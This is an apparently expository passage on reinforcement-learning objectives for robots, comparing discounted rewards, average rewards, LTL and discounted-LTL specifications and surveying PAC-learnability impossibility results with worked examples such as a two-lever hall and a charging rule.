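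Average rewards have the opposite bias to discounted ones. In *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) object that average rewards can neglect important behaviour early in a run. A robot that does nothing for its first year and then begins a perfect patrol has the same long-run average reward as one that begins at once.

### Recurrence as a constraint

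In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) study an agent that maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while keeping the probability of visiting another set infinitely often at or above a threshold. For example, a robot might serve a group of locations as reliably as possible while keeping a minimum probability of returning to its charging station again and again. They note that the scalar costs of ordinary constrained MDPs can specify such requirements only to a limited extent.

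Stationary policies are enough for a constrained MDP with a single discount factor, but an example from Wagner and colleagues shows that they are not enough here. A robot can stay in a hall or take a lift, which carries it with equal probability to the delivery desk or into the pit. It must avoid the pit with probability at least 0.9, so the best policy takes the lift on exactly 20 per cent of runs. No stationary policy does this, because a robot that takes the lift with any positive probability per step will eventually take it. The robot has to choose at random once, at the start, and keep to that choice.

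A discounted budget of 0.1 on falls would again be too lenient. At γ_c = 0.99, it allows a robot to take the lift with probability 0.0025 at each step, and half of the robots that follow this policy eventually fall into the pit.

Another example requires the robot to visit two places again and again, with a junction between them. A deterministic stationary policy always turns the same way at the junction, so it misses one of the two places. The robot can visit both by turning at random or by using one bit of memory to record which place it visited last. Wagner and colleagues prove more generally that, whenever the constraint is feasible, some optimal policy chooses at the start between two randomised stationary policies, or between two deterministic ones that use the extra bit.

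Their method merges each largest possible end component into a single state. Inside a component, a robot that picks at random among the actions that keep it there visits every state infinitely often, so it only has to decide which component to settle in and how to get there. This reduces the recurrence problem to reaching the right components, which the method then turns into an average-reward problem with a constraint. Algorithms for that problem already exist. To merge the states correctly, the learner has to identify the end components, but it does not need exact transition probabilities. The method so far handles only one constraint, and the learned policy may miss the threshold by a small tolerance.

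When the transition probabilities are known, the problem is much easier. Researchers in model checking, the automated verification of systems against formulas, studied problems with several such requirements well before this; Kousha Etessami and colleagues did so in 2008. Once the end components are merged, the unknowns are how often the robot takes each exit, counted without discounting, and the probability that it settles in each component. The probability of satisfying each formula is a sum of settling probabilities, so a linear program can handle several thresholds at once. In the lift example, if x is the probability of taking the lift, the constraint is 0.5x ≤ 0.1 and the solution is x = 0.2.

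Adding a discounted reward complicates this, because discounted and undiscounted visits need separate variables. Savas and colleagues' program for deterministic policies uses both sets of variables and adds a binary variable for each state and action to force the two sets to describe the same policy. The mixed-integer program of Kalagarla and colleagues is similar and can also require minimum levels of additional discounted rewards.

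### A deadline for the next visit

None of these methods makes the robot return to the charger soon, because the rule does not require it. If the robot moves at random along a corridor of 100 squares, it takes about 10,000 steps on average to get from one end to the other. At ten steps a second, that is about 17 minutes for a trip that a direct route completes in ten seconds. The version with the extra bit follows fixed paths and avoids this delay, but a policy that doubles the time between visits after every visit also satisfies G F charger, even though a real battery would run out.

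A designer worried about a flat battery can instead require a visit at least once every N steps. This is a safety property, so it can be expressed with a counter and an undiscounted cost on the first violation, like the deadline for stopping after an alarm. Any robot that always meets the N-step deadline also satisfies the original rule.

The deadline rules out some acceptable robots. Suppose docking fails one time in ten, and the deadline leaves time for ten attempts per visit. Over an endless run, ten failures in a row will almost surely happen, so no policy can meet the deadline forever. Yet the robot still visits the charger infinitely often with probability one. A chance constraint over a finite period avoids this problem. If the robot needs one visit an hour, the probability that it misses a deadline in a year is less than one in a million.

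## What can be learned from finite experience

Exact temporal formulas and long-run averages avoid the errors that discounting causes. But with these objectives, a learner that does not know the transition probabilities may still have a very bad policy after any finite amount of experience, and be unable to tell that it is bad. The strongest argument for using discounted rewards is that they do not have this problem.

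### The PAC-MDP guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, each one observed transition, the learning algorithm must output a policy whose value is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. Yang and colleagues also require that N grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

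The value of a policy for a temporal property is the probability that the policy satisfies it. Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "Deliver within 1,000 steps" is finitary, but the robot's rules about the pit, the alarm, delivery and the charger are not. Even "visit the charger at least once every 1,000 steps" is not finitary, because the robot can still break it at any later time. It becomes finitary only if it covers a fixed period, such as one shift.

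The negative half of the theorem holds even for a learner that can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

### Two worlds that look the same

The proof uses a small example. The robot is in a hall with two levers and pulls one at every step. One lever opens a door to the delivery desk with probability p per pull, and the other opens a trapdoor to the pit with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot does not know which lever is which, so it could be in either of two worlds. If it always pulls the lever for the desk, it almost surely gets there and never falls, but if it always pulls the other lever, it almost surely falls.

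If the door opens with probability p = 0.000001 on each pull, the chance that it opens at least once in 10,000 pulls is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the learner sees 10,000 pulls with no effect, which is equally likely in both worlds.

The learner then has to guess. Whatever policy it chooses, some door eventually opens, and the same pull that leads to the desk in one world leads to the pit in the other. The policy's probabilities of success in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so for any ε below ½, no policy is within ε of the best in both. In at least one world, a learner that has seen no door open picks a bad policy at least half the time. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, it needs ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

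N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.000001, the bound is about 1.6 million samples. It grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no N fixed in advance is large enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. Each such formula has an endless run whose verdict could still be reversed at any step. For the pit rule, this is an endless run of dry steps, which satisfies the rule even though a violation could occur at any step. They label the hall so that waiting there repeats the undecided part of the run. One door leads to a place where this repetition continues forever, and the other leads to the ending that reverses the verdict.

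*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) had already described why an "always" requirement is difficult to learn. A policy that stays safe with probability 1 at each step stays safe forever, while one that does so with any lower probability is certain to fail eventually. No finite number of trials can reliably distinguish the two.

### A second proof, for safety

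Alur and colleagues proved independently in 2021 that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety properties, and they note that the proof can be adapted to reachability. They define a PAC-MDP algorithm as a learner that outputs a policy after every step, with a guarantee that limits the number of bad policies to N over an endless run.

The argument again uses two worlds. In each, one action never causes a disaster and the other has a small chance of causing one. The two actions swap roles between the worlds. If that chance is small enough, the first 2N + 1 steps pass without a disaster at least 90 per cent of the time, and when they do, the learner's experience is the same in both worlds. At most N of its first 2N + 1 policies may be bad in the first world, so at least N + 1 are good there. Because a policy that is good in one world is bad in the other, these same policies are bad in the second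 world, where the limit is also N.

This theorem shows that at least one safety property is unlearnable, while Yang and colleagues show that each non-finitary formula is unlearnable. Alur and colleagues' proof also implies that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for average rewards, because a long-run average can express a safety property exactly.

### Why discounting escapes

Now give the robot a reward of 1 when it reaches the desk, with γ = 0.99. Always pulling the right lever has an expected discounted reward of

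pγ / (1 − γ(1 − p)) ≈ 0.0001,

and always pulling the wrong one has a reward of 0. With a tolerance of ε = 0.01, every policy is close enough to the best in both worlds, so the learner keeps its guarantee whichever lever it picks. It can do so only because the discounted objective ignores what it cannot learn. At ten pulls a second, a robot with the wrong lever falls into the pit after about 28 hours on average.

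Raising γ brings the difficulty back. At γ = 0.999999, the right lever is worth about 0.5, so for any ε below 0.25 the learner must find out which lever is which, and the bound of 1.6 million samples applies again. The number of samples needed for discounted learning must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). Events much less likely than 1 − γ per step have little influence on the discounted value, so the learner can ignore them.

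### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested 15 algorithms, which combined five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three standard learning methods. One of the five was Bozkurt and colleagues' method, which uses two discount factors. The first environment was the two-lever problem, with p ranging from 0.001 to 0.1 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. The second was a grid where the agent failed to move on 60 to 90 per cent of its attempts and some cells trapped it permanently. A learned policy counted as a success if its probability of reaching the goal was within 0.1 of the best.

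In the two-lever problem, the success rate rose from near 0 towards 1 with more samples, but the smaller p was, the more samples the algorithms needed to reach 90 per cent. Results on the grid were similar.

The bound from Yang and colleagues grows only like 1/p, from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001 for δ = 0.1, although they describe the growth as exponential. A learner that pulls a lever until a door opens, and guesses if none does, needs no more samples than that. If the tested algorithms slow down faster than 1/p, the extra slowdown comes from the algorithms. The theorem requires only that the number of samples grow without limit as p shrinks.

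### Stopping at a fixed step

A designer can avoid the impossibility result by writing only finitary rules. To prove that these are learnable, Yang and colleagues combine the world with an automaton and apply an existing algorithm for episodes of H steps. With S product states and A actions, the number of samples is of the order

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε,

ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 product states, four actions, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, the second term is 4 × 10¹⁵, or about 13 million years at ten steps a second. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows how little "learnable" may mean in practice.

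Some rules also change meaning on a finite run. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out that "again and again" and "eventually forever" then both mean that something holds at the last step. A robot that visits the charger only once, at the end of its shift, would satisfy a rule to visit it again and again. The designer has to replace such a rule with explicit deadlines.

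The learnability argument supports a fixed horizon at least as well as it supports discounting. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, a fall at step 900 has full weight, whereas discounting at γ = 0.99 gives it a weight of about 0.0001. A horizon also makes it easier to state what the data support. Suppose one lever has had no effect in 10,000 pulls. With 95 per cent confidence, its chance of opening a door is at most 0.0003 per pull. The risk of a fall is then at most 3 per cent over the next 100 pulls and at most 26 per cent over the next 1,000.

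Discounting is more convenient than a fixed horizon in other ways. A policy for a fixed horizon may have to keep track of the time, and it has no reason to avoid a fall just after the last step. Littman and colleagues prefer a random cut-off partly because the memory then has to record only events, not the passage of time.

### Knowing something about the world

The levers are hard to tell apart only because p may be arbitrarily small. If the learner knows that every possible transition has probability at least p_min, it can eventually treat a transition it has never seen as impossible. It can do so with 99 per cent confidence after 4,603 trials if p_min = 0.001, and after 4.6 million if p_min = 0.000001. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues published an algorithm with a guarantee of this kind in 2014. Another, published by Pranav Ashok and colleagues in 2019, returns the best policy it has found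 within a time limit, with a bound on its error, although that bound can be 1, which is no guarantee.

A designer may be able to read p_min from a simulator's code. For a physical robot, the designer has to guess how likely the rarest possible event is, and safety rules exist in large part to guard against rare events.

Knowing which transitions are possible would settle the two-lever problem at once, since only one lever can open the trapdoor, but it is not enough in general. Suppose each lever can open either door, but when a door opens, the good lever opens the desk's door nine times in ten and the bad lever opens the trapdoor nine times in ten. Both worlds have the same possible transitions, so the learner still has to wait for doors to open. According to Alur and colleagues' 2021 paper, a 2014 algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu assumes that the possible transitions are known. Yang and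 colleagues add that its guarantee depends on how long the MDP takes to reach a steady state.

More recent guarantees rely on other quantities. Mateo Perez and colleagues used the mixing time in 2023, and Jakub Svoboda and colleagues used the expected conditional distance in 2024. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the expected conditional distance to turn-based games.

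Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, do without prior knowledge of p_min by guessing it. In stage k, their algorithm sets its guess for p_min, its tolerance ε and its failure probability δ all to 1/2ᵏ. It then simulates as many runs as these values require and computes a policy. The proof has three steps:

1. Once the guess is at or below the true p_min, every later stage has a PAC guarantee.
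2. Once ε is below the gap between the best value and the next best among deterministic stationary policies, any such policy within ε of the best is exactly optimal.
3. Almost surely only finitely many stages fail, for the same reason as in the average-reward method of Le, Wagner and colleagues.

The algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies from some stage on. The result extends to LTL, because every LTL problem reduces to reaching a target set of states in a product MDP.

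With p = 0.000001, the guess first falls below p at stage 20. At stage 10, the algorithm's guessed lower bound on nonzero transition probabilities is still about 0.001, so it may choose the wrong lever. If p is unknown, there is no way to tell whether the algorithm has reached the stage where its guess is below p. Palasamudram and colleagues report that optimal policies emerge quickly on standard benchmarks, but this does not help a user whose environment may contain much rarer events.

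They present their result as much stronger than that of Le and colleagues, although both methods eventually output only optimal policies. The advance is more in showing how the critical stage depends on the MDP's probabilities and the gap between policies.

Another compromise is to approximate LTL with discount factors close to 1. Yang and colleagues conjecture that methods of this kind are PAC-learnable at any fixed setting, but the guarantee would cover the approximation and not the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which proposes a new method with a more flexible discounting scheme, notes that how to choose these settings remains unclear, even with some knowledge of the environment.

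### Temporal operators that expire

Instead of approximating LTL, a designer can change the logic itself. In geometric LTL (GLTL), which Littman and colleagues introduced, each temporal operator has a fixed probability e of expiring at every step. "Always avoid the pit" then succeeds if the operator expires before the robot falls. If the robot falls with probability p at each step, the formula fails with probability

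p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − e)).

This changes smoothly with p, so small errors in the estimated probabilities have little effect. With e = 0.01, estimating a risk of 0.001 as zero changes the result by about 0.09.

This failure probability equals the expected discounted cost of a first fall, with γ_c = 1 − e, so GLTL has the same flaw at the pit as a constrained MDP. With e = 0.01, GLTL still ranks the robot that drives along the edge forever above the one that crosses the plank once.

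GLTL adds memory. Littman and colleagues consider an agent that should reach a goal without touching a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. The other leads cleanly to the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise traps the agent in a bad state forever. The second route is clearly better for this task. But with γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty for every step in a bad state, no penalty size makes the agent choose it, because a trapped agent is penalized at every step. A GLTL formula records the first contact and counts it once, so it ranks the routes correctly.

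### Truth values between 0 and 1

Alur, Bastani and colleagues object that GLTL has no clear meaning when one temporal operator is nested inside another. They use a version of discounted LTL with strict exponential discounting. Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman proposed the original logic. Each run gets a truth value between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is the average over its runs. Steps are numbered from 0, and λ is the discount factor.

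| Formula | Value of a run |
|---|---|
| Eventually p | λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and 0 if it never does |
| Always p | 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does |
| Not φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |

This logic has a PAC-MDP algorithm. With λ = 0.99, nothing that happens after 459 steps can change a value by more than 0.01, so the algorithm solves a 459-step problem and records the whole history of labels. Even with a single proposition, there are up to 2⁴⁵⁹ histories, so the theorem shows that learning is possible but doesn't give a practical method.

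When all operators in a discounted LTL formula share one discount factor, Alur and colleagues show that the formula can be translated into a finite reward machine whose discounted reward equals the formula's value on every run, so ordinary learning algorithms apply. Exact LTL has no such translation. If the operators' discount factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory, and computing one was still an open problem in 2023, even with known transition probabilities.

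The truth values can also reward strange behaviour. Suppose the robot has to leave a clean hall to deliver a parcel, and the formula requires it to deliver the parcel eventually and to always stay in the hall. No policy can satisfy this formula in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, if the parcel counts as delivered the moment the robot leaves, the best policy waits 69 steps and then delivers, which gives both halves of the formula a value of about 0.5.

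The result is worse for the charger rule, "always eventually at the charger". Each step i has a shortfall of λⁱ(1 − λᵈ), where d is the number of steps until the next visit, and the value of the run is 1 minus the largest shortfall. At λ = 0.99, a robot that visits the charger every tenth step forever scores 0.91, while one that sits at the charger for the first 500 steps (50 seconds) and then never returns scores 0.99.
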